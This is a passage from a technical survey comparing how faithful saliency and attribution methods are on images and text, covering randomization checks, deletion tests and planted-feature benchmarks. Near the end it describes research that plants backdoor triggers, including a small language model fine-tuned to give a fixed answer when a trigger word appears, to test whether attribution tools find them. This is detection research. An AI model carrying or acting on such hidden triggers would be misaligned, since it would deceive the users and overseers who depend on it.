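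Yona and Greenfeld, who judged the maps by eye, showed that Guided Backpropagation can be sensitive to a network's weights. Their result doesn't make the method safe to use on ordinary photographs, where its maps still can't distinguish a trained network from a random one. Chaszczewicz likewise concludes that a failure shows how strongly a network's architecture shapes the map for a particular combination of method and task. The same objection applies to text. In "it is such a fantastic movie", any sensible map highlights "fantastic", and BERT's pretrained layers may well react strongly to that word before anyone trains a classifier on top of them.

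Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that randomizing from the top leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers ignore a patch of lake, no random layer above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomization. Units that were strongly active also tend to stay influential. If one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, the chance that the less active group has the larger effect on the next unit under random weights, whether positive or negative, is about 6%.

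Residual connections preserve even more, because they carry a layer's input past the randomized weights. When Binder and colleagues randomized a layer in ResNet-34, an image network with residual connections, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful saliency map should also stay similar. Transformers have residual connections too, so the same argument applies to transformer language models.

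The other problem is that noisy maps score well. Structural similarity depends on how the two maps vary together within each patch, and pure noise doesn't vary with anything, so a map of random numbers gets nearly the best possible score. This favours gradient maps, which are already speckled. In an experiment with 1,000 photographs, Guided Backpropagation and several kinds of layer-wise relevance propagation were much better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients at finding regions whose blurring lowered the output. Yet Guided Backpropagation does worse than all three in the randomization test. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a map at all, but can't rank the methods that pass.

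Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair it. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing, and randomizes from the bottom up. The gradient methods then looked less sensitive to the weights, and the largest gap between methods shrank slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The other version drops the comparison of maps altogether and measures

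(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

Here ξ is the entropy of a map's scores, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values. A positive result means the map's entropy rose when the whole network was randomized. No single method did best on all the image tasks.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out structural similarity because of the objections by Binder and colleagues. It also shows how easily a method can get a perfect score. On a fully randomized ResNet-50, hiding superpixels no longer changed the output, so LIME and Kernel SHAP returned blank maps, which count as having zero similarity to the originals, the best possible score.

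Passing the test is therefore weak evidence for a method. Sarpong and Commey call the test necessary but not sufficient. Suppose software used a model's weights to seed a random number generator and gave each word or pixel a random number. The method would pass, because the heatmap would change completely whenever the weights did, but the heatmap would explain nothing. A pass doesn't show that the highlighted features affected the output, that their order is right, or that a person could learn anything from the map. Failure rules a method out only if the randomization really changed what the network computes.

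### Random baselines for language models

Zafar and colleagues also ran a deletion test on the untrained classifiers. They removed tokens in order of their attribution scores until the prediction changed, and every attribution method required fewer removals than a random order did. For BERT on SST-2, Kernel SHAP required almost half as many. A faithful method ought to find the words that change a model's output even if the model is useless, so this result, which they count as a failure, is better read as a warning about the deletion test. A good score on the test doesn't show that the model learned anything sensible. Their advice to report an untrained model's score alongside that of the explained model makes sense on either reading.

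Later randomization tests on language models have mostly examined sparse autoencoders instead of word heatmaps. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies of them. Another language model then wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict where the feature would be active. In many settings these predictions were about as accurate for the random models as for the trained ones, particularly for the larger models. The features of the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the usual scores don't capture this difference.

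In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact but fixed some of the autoencoder's weights at or near random values and trained the rest. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model's answers, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. Such scores alone therefore can't justify the hope of replacing context-dependent words with more meaningful features. Neither study tested whether attribution scores for those features are faithful.

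*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes random networks as a standard point of comparison. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a dead fish appeared to respond to photographs of people because the analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. In the paper's example, 300 film-review sentences are fed to a BERT model with random weights. Some of the model's internal components correlated with the reviews' sentiment, and a simple classifier could predict the sentiment from its activations with better than chance accuracy. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, but the classifier's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network can still pass on information about which words a review contains. Comparing the trained model with a random one shows how much of the result depends on training, and randomizing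 only some of the layers can show where in the network that part comes from.

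## Deletion tests that score the same methods on both

Deletion tests remove features in the order of their scores and measure how much the model's output changes, so they check more directly than randomization tests whether a heatmap highlights the right features. They work for both pixels and words, so researchers have used them to compare methods on images and text.

### Deletion scores for a four-word review

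Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that "a dull, slow film" is a negative review, and a heatmap ranks the words in the order "dull", "slow", "film", "a". Removing the words one at a time might give these confidences:

| Words removed | Highest score first | Lowest score first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

MoRF (most relevant first) is the average drop in the middle column, and LeRF (least relevant first) is the average drop in the right-hand column. ABPC, the area between the perturbation curves, is the difference between them:

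MoRF = (0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 5 = 0.28

LeRF = (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.4) / 5 = 0.10

ABPC = 0.28 − 0.10 = 0.18

A good ranking has a high MoRF, a low LeRF and therefore a high ABPC.

Papers on text often report comprehensiveness and sufficiency instead. Sarpong and Commey define comprehensiveness as the drop in confidence when the top k features are removed, and sufficiency as the drop when only the top k are kept. A low sufficiency score is therefore good, despite the name. For k = 1, removing "dull" lowers the confidence by 0.2, and keeping only "dull" lowers it by 0.1. These are single points on the same two curves.

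Papers on images usually report deletion, where lower is better, and insertion, where higher is better, as in the tests of VTRACE. But the direction varies between papers. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* removes 5% of the tokens at a time and counts how often the predicted label flips, so a high deletion score is good and a high insertion score is bad. Counting flips also misses changes in confidence that don't flip the label, as in the example above, where the confidence never falls below 0.5.

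MoRF is hard to interpret alone, because removing almost anything damages an input. In *M4*, a benchmark for images and text, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on the image classifier ResNet-50. Removing pixels in random order gave a MoRF score of 0.599, not far below the 0.709 for Integrated Gradients. ABPC subtracts the damage that any order of removal would do, so a random ranking scores about zero. Random order had an ABPC score of 0.008, compared with 0.377 for Integrated Gradients.

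The scores also depend on what replaces the deleted features, partly because some replacements produce inputs unlike the training data. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of replacement can change which attribution method ranks highest on deletion and insertion. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which scores methods on six language models, recommends comparing deletion results only when they use the same replacement. Pixels and words can't have the same replacement, so a deletion score of 0.3 on photographs doesn't mean the same thing as 0.3 on reviews. The methods' rankings are easier to compare across images and text than their scores.

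### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2017. Their measure, Sensitivity-n, uses the size of the scores as well as their order. A method satisfies it if the scores of any n features add up to the change in the output when those features are set to zero. This is the same as completeness when n is the total number of features.

The "not bad" example shows why a method can satisfy Sensitivity-n for one value of n and fail it for another. The occlusion scores, 1.2 and 0.6, are the effects of removing each word, so occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1. But they don't add up to 0.4, the effect of removing both. The Shapley values, 0.5 and −0.1, do add up to 0.4, but neither matches the effect of removing its word.

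Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they studied can satisfy the property for every n only if the model behaves linearly. They therefore measured how close each method came. For each input and each n, they drew 100 random sets of n features and correlated the sum of the scores with the change in the output. They then averaged the correlations over about 1,000 inputs per dataset. The methods were occlusion of single features, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input. The image models classified handwritten digits, small photographs and ImageNet pictures. Two text models, a shallow network and an LSTM, classified film reviews.

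DeepLIFT's ranking changed most clearly between images and text. It closely matched Integrated Gradients on the image models, with less computation, but did much worse on the LSTM. DeepLIFT's scores don't add up correctly when the LSTM's gates multiply two signals together. On a shallow network given the same reviews, all five methods gave equivalent results because the network did little more than add up its words, so the failure came from the LSTM's design and not from the text. Relevance propagation similarly failed on digit classifiers with certain activation functions, even though the type of data stayed the same.

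Occlusion was best at predicting the effect of removing one feature, since that is what it measures, but it got worse in every experiment as more features were removed. For example, in a deletion test on one handwritten zero, removing pixels in occlusion's order lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, Integrated Gradients' order had lowered it more. A comprehensiveness score with a small k would rank occlusion higher here, while a score that covers the whole curve could rank Integrated Gradients higher.

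### The M4 benchmark

M4 covers more models. Li, Du and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each class, with nine image classifiers. For text they used film reviews with five language models that classify sentiment. They scored attributions with up to five measures:

- MoRF.
- ABPC.
- Infidelity, the error in predicting the effect of random changes to the input from the scores.
- PScore, the similarity between a heatmap and the average heatmap that the same method produces for several models.
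- SynScore, the match between a heatmap and coloured patches that the researchers painted on pictures and trained models to rely on. (The next section covers tests of this kind.)

They then standardised each measure within each model, so that a method's result became its distance from the average method in standard deviations, z. The total is

total = z(MoRF) + z(ABPC) + z(PScore) − z(infidelity) + z(SynScore)

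These are the totals, where higher is better. Bidirectional Explanations, which combines attention with gradients, has two versions. The rollout column shows Chefer and colleagues' gradient-weighted version of rollout.

| Model | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | Weighted rollout | Bidirectional (two versions) | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Images** | | | | | | |
| MobileNet-V3 | 0.05 | 0.57 | −0.62 | | | |
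| VGG16 | 3.8 | 1.4 | −5.2 | | | |
| ResNet-50 | −0.54 | −0.67 | 1.2 | | | |
| ResNet-101 | 1.0 | −0.38 | −0.65 | | | |
| ResNet-152 | 1.6 | −1.1 | −0.53 | | | |
| ViT small | −2.7 | −2.3 | | −0.74 | 3.0, 2.8 | |
| ViT base | −1.9 | −0.79 | | −1.8 | 2.6, 1.9 | |
| ViT large | 0.87 | 0.28 | | −4.8 | 1.7, 2.0 | |
| ViT MAE | −3.1 | −0.99 | | −5.7 | 4.9, 4.8 | |
| **Text** | | | | | | |
| DistilBERT | −0.69 | −5.1 | | 0.10 | 1.9, 2.8 | 1.0 |
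| BERT base | 2.0 | −5.6 | | 0.54 | 1.2, 1.5 | 0.3 |
| BERT large | 0.49 | −4.1 | | 1.5 | −0.94, −0.46 | 3.5 |
| ERNIE 2.0 | 1.0 | −3.7 | | −1.2 | 1.3, 0.78 | 1.9 |
| RoBERTa | 2.9 | −2.5 | | −0.41 | −0.06, 0.48 | −0.42 |

SmoothGrad came last on all five language models, but on only two of the nine image models, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. Li, Du and colleagues suggest that the amount of noise is hard to set for embeddings. If so, a different setting might have done better, and the result is weaker evidence against smoothing in general than against SmoothGrad as they ran it. Ding and colleagues had found that SmoothGrad greatly improved gradient scores on a translation transformer.

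Bidirectional Explanations came first on all four vision transformers. It was also above average on most of the language models, but came first only on DistilBERT. Integrated Gradients came first on BERT base and RoBERTa, and LIME came first on BERT large and ERNIE. No method came first on every model, and rankings sometimes changed even between similar networks. Grad-CAM, for example, came first on ResNet-50 and last on ResNet-101.

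Only Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad ran on all fourteen models. Integrated Gradients beat SmoothGrad on every language model but on only five of the nine image models, and it lost on three of the four vision transformers. The language models were all transformers too, so the difference between convolutional networks and transformers can't explain why the ranking changed between images and text. The image and language models also differed in their data, training and noise setting.

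### What the M4 totals leave out

Li, Du and colleagues standardised the scores within each model, so the totals in every row add up to about zero. The table therefore compares methods with each other but can't show whether attributions are more faithful on text than on images. It could look the same even if every text heatmap were excellent and every image heatmap worthless.

The raw scores wouldn't answer that question either, because confidence can fall further on images than on text regardless of how good the heatmaps are. An ImageNet classifier chooses between 1,000 labels, so its confidence in one of them can fall almost to zero once the evidence is deleted. A sentiment classifier chooses between two labels, so its confidence may stay near 50% without any evidence. The largest possible drop is then about twice as big for images.

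M4's breakdown by measure also differs between the two data types, with all five measures for images but only MoRF, ABPC and PScore for text. It leaves out SynScore, which depends on patches painted on pictures, and for RoBERTa, whose vocabulary differs from the other models', it also leaves out PScore. If the text totals contain only these measures, the lowest possible total for one of six methods is about −6.7, or −4.5 for RoBERTa. SmoothGrad's −5.6 on BERT base would then be near the minimum, and its −2.5 on RoBERTa would look milder partly because one measure is missing.

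Standardising also turns tiny differences into large ones, as the raw scores for ResNet-50 show:

| Method | MoRF | ABPC | PScore | Infidelity (lower is better) | SynScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 0.835 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 0.812 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.820 | 2.323 | 0.998 |

All three methods located the painted patches almost perfectly, but the 0.002 gap in their SynScores accounts for about 2.4 points in the totals, more than the difference between Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. Without SynScore, SmoothGrad would move from last place to first.

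The choice of measure matters even between the two deletion scores, MoRF and ABPC. Their correlation across all combinations of model and method was only 0.29, although ABPC is MoRF minus LeRF. PScore had a correlation of 0.58 with ABPC and practically none with MoRF. PScore is questionable as a measure of faithfulness because it rewards a method for giving similar heatmaps for different models, even if the models rely on different features.

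Li, Du and colleagues left LIME out of the image comparison because it scores superpixels, which they considered unfair to the other methods. They also note that the test partly explains LIME's strong results on text, since LIME learns its scores by hiding words, and MoRF and ABPC also hide words. The only language task was sentiment, where one or two words often provide much of the evidence. M4's results therefore can't be used to predict how the methods would rank on tasks such as question answering or entailment, where the answer depends on relations between words.

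### DeepFaith

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared methods on twelve tasks using ten measures. Six tasks used images (ImageNet photographs or retina scans), four used text (film reviews or news articles), and two used tables (about people's health and wholesale customers). For each task, they ranked the methods on every measure and averaged the ranks.

Six existing methods appeared in all twelve tasks. Their average ranks for each type of data are shown below, where lower is better. Fifteen methods were ranked on images and nine on text and tables, so only the order within a column is meaningful.

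| Method | Images | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 6.5 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 7.3 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Kernel SHAP | 8.2 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Occlusion | 8.8 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| LIME | 9.4 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| Plain gradient | 11.6 | 5.4 | 3.9 |

Of these six, occlusion rose from fourth place on images to first on text, while DeepLIFT fell from second place to last. Occlusion may have risen because it hid one token at a time on text, whereas on images it slid a square 50 pixels wide, so each score mixed the effects of several patches. The multiplying gates that caused problems for DeepLIFT in 2017 may explain its poor results on the LSTMs, but it also did badly on the text transformers.

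These rankings are less reliable than the use of ten measures would suggest. LIME and Kernel SHAP ran with only ten samples per explanation, for pictures with 196 patches and texts of up to 500 tokens. Kernel SHAP needs at least about as many samples as features, so its scores were probably close to meaningless. Yet on film reviews with an LSTM, it got 0.994 out of 1 on monotonicity correlation, while Integrated Gradients got 0.048. Kernel SHAP did far worse than Integrated Gradients on the deletion score for the same task (0.508 against 0.167, where lower is better), but an average rank gives both measures equal weight.

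On the news articles, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients scored the same to three decimal places on at least eight of the ten measures, for both networks. Two different methods are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so something in the set-up may have made their heatmaps nearly the same. On the health table, all eight existing methods had the same score on each of four measures. The detailed results in the appendix are also the same for one ImageNet task and one retina task. Leaving out that ImageNet task doesn't change the ranking of the six methods on images.

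DeepFaith is also the name of the paper's own method, a network that learns to produce attributions. It had the best average rank on all twelve tasks, although occlusion tied with it on both news tasks. This is weak evidence that its attributions are more faithful, because Guo and colleagues used all ten measures to select the explanations it learned from. They also trained it to maximise the correlation between summed scores and changes in the output, which is almost the same quantity Ancona and colleagues used as a test.

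DeepFaith can't confirm M4's main findings, because it didn't test SmoothGrad or Bidirectional Explanations. Where the two studies overlap, they partly disagree. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, M4 ranks Grad-CAM above Integrated Gradients, while DeepFaith ranks Integrated Gradients higher, with an average rank of 5.4 against 7.0. On film reviews, LIME beat Integrated Gradients on three of M4's five models but on neither of DeepFaith's two, though DeepFaith's ten samples were too few for a fair test of LIME. In both studies, the ranking changes with the model. In DeepFaith, layer-wise relevance propagation had average ranks of 4.5 to 5.4 on the convolutional image networks and 10.2 to 12.0 on the image transformer.

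### Broader benchmarks and newer tests

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, compared 17 methods on 20 measures, 11 of them for faithfulness. They tested photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, which describe a shape by points on its surface. The rankings stayed fairly similar between datasets and networks of the same type but changed a lot between types of data. LIME's median faithfulness rank was 16th of 17 on photographs and 6th of 14 on point clouds, which have fewer input dimensions. So the type of data can matter even when no language is involved, although the networks also differed between types of data.

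Klein and colleagues also found that measures of the same property often contradict each other. On photographs, the measures agreed significantly better than random rankings would in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and a relative of Grad-CAM. They therefore warn against averaging standardised scores, which is what M4 does. They recommend ranking the methods separately on each measure and reporting how much the ranks vary. They left out language because they think its separate methods and measures make a large comparison infeasible.

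No benchmark from 2026 appears to have repeated M4's comparison of images and text. Yuan and colleagues come closest in one respect, because they avoided comparing different networks and tasks by testing attributions for the same response from a single vision-language model each time. They ran deletion and insertion once with image patches alone and once with patches and words ranked together. A third run with words alone would have allowed a more direct comparison of the two input types.

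Other recent work tests only images, and some of it trains methods on the tests used to score them. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce heatmaps that score well on deletion and insertion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises heatmaps for the insertion score minus the deletion score, and evaluates them with two kinds of replacement because the result can depend on such settings. Kavak and Wachinger criticise an earlier method, DiffIG, for steering its paths with a reward based on its own test measure, but DiffIG kept 96% to 99% of its best score when its developers turned the steering off.

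Training on a deletion test can be legitimate, since finding the features whose removal changes the output is one reasonable aim for an attribution. But a network can also score well on the test by learning which removals produce strange inputs that the classifier handles unreliably.

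## Tests with planted features

When a heatmap scores poorly on a deletion test, either the heatmap or the test may be at fault, and researchers can't tell which because they don't know which features the model used. They can get around this by planting a feature in the training data and choosing the labels so that a model can succeed only by using it. They then check whether the attribution method finds that feature.

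Suppose someone labels film reviews "positive" or "negative" by tossing a coin, then adds the word "zebra" to every positive one. A classifier that is 99% accurate on new reviews made the same way must rely on "zebra", since nothing else in the text predicts the label. A faithful heatmap of a positive review should highlight that word.

The test reviews look like the training reviews, so the classifier doesn't have to process texts with strange gaps. Redundant clues also cause less trouble. Zhou and colleagues note that a deletion test wrongly scores the first clue it removes as useless if a second clue is enough for the model to make the same prediction.

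Tests with planted features rely on the assumption that the classifier uses only the planted feature. High accuracy proves that it uses "zebra", but not that it uses no other words. Its score might be +5 with "zebra" and −5 without it, with other words moving the score by up to 0.5. It would still classify every text correctly, and a faithful heatmap would give those other words small nonzero scores. The tests also rely on the assumption that a method that finds planted features will find natural ones.

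### Birds with watermarks

Zhou and colleagues plant a feature in four steps:

1. Keep each label with probability r, and otherwise switch it to the other class.
2. Alter the inputs according to their new labels, for example by adding a watermark to all the positive ones.
3. Train a model and check that its accuracy is above max(r, 1 − r), the most it could reach without the planted feature.
4. Measure the share of the attribution that falls in the planted region:

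share = Σ |φᵢ| over the region / Σ |φᵢ| over the whole input

Step 1 matters because a model might otherwise ignore the planted feature. In an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, the background perfectly predicted the animal, and the dataset's creators expected heatmaps to highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on this dataset could also be accurate using the animals alone.

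The region in step 4 has to include every place where the feature could appear. If positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones at the bottom, a model can recognise a negative picture by its empty top edge.

For the image experiments, they collected photographs of several easily confused bird species, 1,200 per species. They planted five kinds of artefact: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise and a text watermark. With r at 0.5, they trained 100 networks, each to separate two similar species, and kept the 70% that were more than 95% accurate. They then tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP.

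No method consistently put nearly all of its attribution in the planted region. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture. A map of random scores would put 40% there.

These shares may make the maps seem worse than they look to a viewer. A patch that covers 4% of a 224 by 224 pixel image has about 2,000 pixels, with 48,000 outside it. If each pixel in the patch scores 10 and every other pixel scores 1, the patch stands out clearly but gets only 29% of the attribution.

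The methods were often better at finding a watermark than at showing that its absence had led to a negative answer. Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible each artefact was, for example by printing the watermark in letters from 7 to 15 pixels high. They found no level of visibility at which the methods began to work. SHAP gave larger watermarks a larger share of the attribution, but the other combinations of method and artefact showed no consistent trend. SHAP's pattern is unhelpful in practice because people most need help finding artefacts they can't easily see.

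In another experiment, they raised r so that the birds themselves became more informative. They calculated from Shapley values that, for a perfect classifier, the planted feature should then get at least 1.5 − r of the attribution, or 70% when r is 0.8. The share SHAP assigned to the watermark clearly fell as r rose, as it should, but the shares it assigned to the other artefacts did not.

### "A" and "the" in beer reviews

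For text, Zhou and colleagues gave random labels to 12,000 beer reviews. They changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. An LSTM with an attention layer learned the rule and was over 97% accurate, but only 8.6% of its attention fell on articles, which made up 7.9% of the words.

They then made the test harder by changing the articles in both halves of each review but linking only one half to the label. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average over 11 training runs, while the uninformative articles in the first half received about 12.6%.

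Rationale models, which select some words and then classify the review from those words alone, did better. They selected almost exactly the right words in the simple version, but in the harder version they missed some informative articles and selected useless ones.

The study can't show whether saliency methods work better on images or on text, because Zhou and colleagues didn't run any of the five image methods on the reviews. The attention result can be explained by the LSTM, which mixes information from neighbouring words before the attention layer. The model can therefore attend to "beer" and still get information about which article came before it. This makes attention weights a poor guide to which input words the model used. Gradient methods trace the effect back to the words themselves and might have done better.

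### Mosaics of pictures and sentences

*Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 2021) tests ordinary classifiers without planting anything in their training data. The method arranges four pictures in a square, two from a target class and two from other classes, and produces a heatmap for the target class. The Focus score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the two target pictures. Random attribution would score 0.5. On mosaics of cats and dogs, Grad-CAM scored 0.94 with a trained network and 0.49 with a random one.

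Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, do the same with sentences. They join two or four sentences that the model classifies correctly, half of them from the target class. Positive scores should fall on the target sentences and negative scores on the others, so

TextFocus = (positive scores on target sentences + negative scores on other sentences) / all scores

where every score counts by its size, divided by the length of its sentence. The models were versions of DistilBERT for film-review excerpts (SST-2), full reviews (IMDB) and the emotions in tweets.

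The table shows average scores. The image column covers three networks on two collections (cats and dogs, and museum artworks) because all six image methods ran only on these. The text column covers all three text collections.

| Method | Focus (images) | TextFocus (sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.90 | |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.87 | |
| LIME | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.69 | |
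| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | |
| Plain gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | | about 0.5 |

Only LIME and Integrated Gradients appear in both columns. LIME did well in both. Integrated Gradients was close to random on pictures but was the best of six methods on sentences. It scored higher than LIME on tweets (0.943 against 0.845) and slightly higher on SST-2 (0.918 against 0.902), but lower on IMDB (0.830 against 0.852).

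Much of this reversal may come from how the scores are summed. Integrated Gradients gives each pixel its own score, and positive and negative scores often alternate between neighbours. Suppose four pixels in a target picture score +5, −3, +4 and −4, and four in another picture score +4, −5, +3 and −4. The totals are +2 and −2, so the method separates the pictures correctly. Focus counts only the positive scores, which total 9 and 7, so it gives 9/16, or about 0.56. On text, each token's score is already a sum over hundreds of embedding dimensions, so a lot of noise cancels before TextFocus is computed. Grad-CAM and LIME score whole regions, which avoids the problem on pictures.

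The tests also used different settings for Integrated Gradients. The picture version used a black baseline and 30 steps. The text version used the token for unknown words as its baseline and added steps until the scores summed to within 1% of the correct total. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) extends Focus with measures that also count negative scores, which makes the picture test more like the text test.

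The plain gradient scored low on text because Mariotti and colleagues averaged it over the embedding dimensions, which ranks words just as the poorly justified plain sum does. They couldn't have tested the L2 norm fairly with TextFocus, because it has no sign. In a review that is half praise and half complaint, the norm should highlight both halves, so its TextFocus score would be about 0.5 even if it were faithful.

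Another limitation of mosaics is that evidence for a class can appear in pictures of other classes. When Arias-Duart and colleagues looked at mosaics with low scores, they found a heatmap for "peacock" that highlighted the round patch on an iguana's jaw. The patch resembles the eye-shaped spots on a peacock's feathers, so the heatmap may have correctly shown the model's mistake. Text has the same problem, since a positive review can contain complaints.

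### Shortcuts in reviews

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted artificial tokens in SST-2, IMDB and a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They used three rules:

- Single token: one token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- Token in context: those tokens determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

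The training data consisted of the original texts plus 20% more with planted tokens. The models were tested on texts whose labels followed the planted rule, and all of them passed. A model trained on the combined data had to be close to 100% accurate, to show that it had learned the rule, and a second model trained only on the original texts had to do no better than chance.

Their main measure is precision, the fraction of the top-ranked tokens that belong to the rule. They checked the top token for the first rule and the top two for the others. These are averages over the three collections:

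| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

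Integrated Gradients used the mask token as its baseline on BERT and zeros on the LSTM. It did no better than gradient times input on BERT when the baseline was zeros.

The norm of the gradient was nearly perfect on BERT and poor on most of the LSTM tests, while gradient times input showed the opposite pattern. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. The texts and rules were the same for both networks, so the architecture alone can determine which method works. Averaging the gradient over dimensions instead of taking its norm cut precision on BERT to about 0.42, consistent with the poor TextFocus result.

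Integrated Gradients looks much weaker here than on TextFocus, even though the models are similar (DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT). TextFocus requires only that scores fall in the right sentence, and a sentiment sentence often has several helpful words. Here the method has to rank one or two exact tokens above all others. Its scores could be precise enough to pass TextFocus but not this test.

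The harder rules lowered most of the scores. On the LSTM, gradient times input found the single token every time, but its precision for the token in context was only 0.35 on IMDB. A method that finds one-word shortcuts may therefore miss shortcuts that depend on several words in a fixed order, such as "3 out of 10", which some review classifiers have learned to rely on.

### Triggers in pictures and prompts

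Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted triggers in an ImageNet classifier. For example, they pasted a small smiley face into some training pictures and labelled them "bullfrog". Their attribution tests used four such patches. Each appeared in one in 3,000 training pictures, but the network learned to give the planted label over 90% of the time when the patch was present. The researchers blurred the patches' edges so that the network couldn't use the edges as a clue.

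They then ran 16 attribution methods from the Captum library on 100 pictures with triggers, using two networks. They correlated each heatmap with a mask that was 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and compared the results with those of an edge detector. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, though the plain gradient, LIME and three others did modestly better than it on average.

Occlusion had an advantage because it covers one block of the picture at a time, and the trigger was a block. Casper and colleagues warn that it works poorly on very small or large features and on combinations of features. The measure can also give a faithful map a low score. If the network recognises the smiley by its mouth, a faithful map should highlight only the mouth, but a map that highlights a quarter of the patch and nothing else has a correlation of only about 0.48 with the mask. Still, a method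 that can't beat an edge detector on a trigger this strong would be a poor tool for finding unknown faults.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) combines tests with planted features for images, text and tables in a single package. Its images show shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. When the background was unrelated to the label, Integrated Gradients put 94.9% of its attribution inside the shape's outline on a convolutional network and 67.5% on a vision transformer. When some shapes appeared more often with certain backgrounds, the share fell to about half on both networks. A faithful method should show a fall if the networks used the background.

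For text, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to answer with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They made two versions. Both responded to the trigger every time, but the second was trained so hard on it that its accuracy on a set of maths problems fell to 8.0%, from about 50%. The score is roughly the trigger's share of the positive attribution:

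| Method | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Integrated Gradients came last on both versions. Compared with Focus and TextFocus, its results are reversed, good on pictures and bad on text, so the type of data alone can't explain its performance. Lee and colleagues, like Sanyal and Ren, blame the straight path between embeddings, but the method follows the same kind of path on DistilBERT and did well there.

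The low scores in the first column may be partly correct. The first version always gives the trigger response, but the probability of that response may also depend on the rest of the prompt. Only the heavily trained version, which is damaged, seems to rely on the trigger alone.

For tables, Lee and colleagues set many of the networks' weights by hand, so they know exactly what each feature does. One test exposed a fault in Captum's version of DeepLIFT. The method's error was 62.9 on a task where it should have been close to zero, and it fell to 0.000 once they explained the right layer and corrected the normalisation. A deletion test could have shown that DeepLIFT did badly, but probably not that the software was at fault.

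### One table of numbers, read two ways

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), Ismail, Gunady and colleagues built 70 artificial datasets. Each example is a grid with 50 measurements at each of 50 time steps. To plant a signal, they added a constant to some cells for one class and subtracted it for the other. They tested ten attribution methods on recurrent networks, temporal convolutional networks and transformers, and reported results for models that were over 95% accurate.

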